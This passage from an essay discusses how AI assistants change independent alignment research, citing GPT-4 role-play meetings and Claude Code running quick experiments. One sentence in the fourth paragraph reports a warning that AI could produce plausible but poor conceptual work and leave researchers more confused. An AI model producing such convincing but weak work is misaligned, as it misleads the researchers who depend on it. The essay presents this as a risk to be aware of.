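All of these arguments date from before AI systems could do much of a researcher's work. One independent researcher made an early attempt to use AI systems as colleagues, writing up imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project. The researcher found that this helped to balance priorities, and that GPT-4 could play each part.

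By February 2026, AI assistants were replacing some human help. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher quoted in Willison (2026), used to explore a new idea by putting together something clumsy or asking a student to run a short test. Now Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could give a first answer after a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time. Papailiopoulos did not know what this would mean for research in the long term.

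This removes one of the main disadvantages of working alone, at least for experiments. Independent researchers who wanted colleagues to share the coding and look for mistakes can now get much of that help from an AI assistant, and models have improved considerably since February. But in Papailiopoulos's account, the assistant replaced the student, while an experienced researcher still chose the question and judged the answer. A beginner may get answers just as quickly without knowing which matter.

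Conceptual work is harder to check. One forum writer thought Claude Code could get quite far on conceptual alignment questions if it ran for a week, but found this too expensive. The writer also repeated Wentworth's warning that AI might produce plausible but poor work and leave researchers more confused. An independent researcher without critical readers is particularly at risk of being misled this way, though a small team whose members share assumptions could make the same mistake.

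Organisations also have these assistants, and can usually afford to run them for longer. A lone researcher can therefore do far more than in 2020 and still fall further behind a well-funded team. The gap is most likely to narrow on problems where one person's idea matters more than computing power, and people like Wentworth and Kosoy had already chosen to work on such problems.
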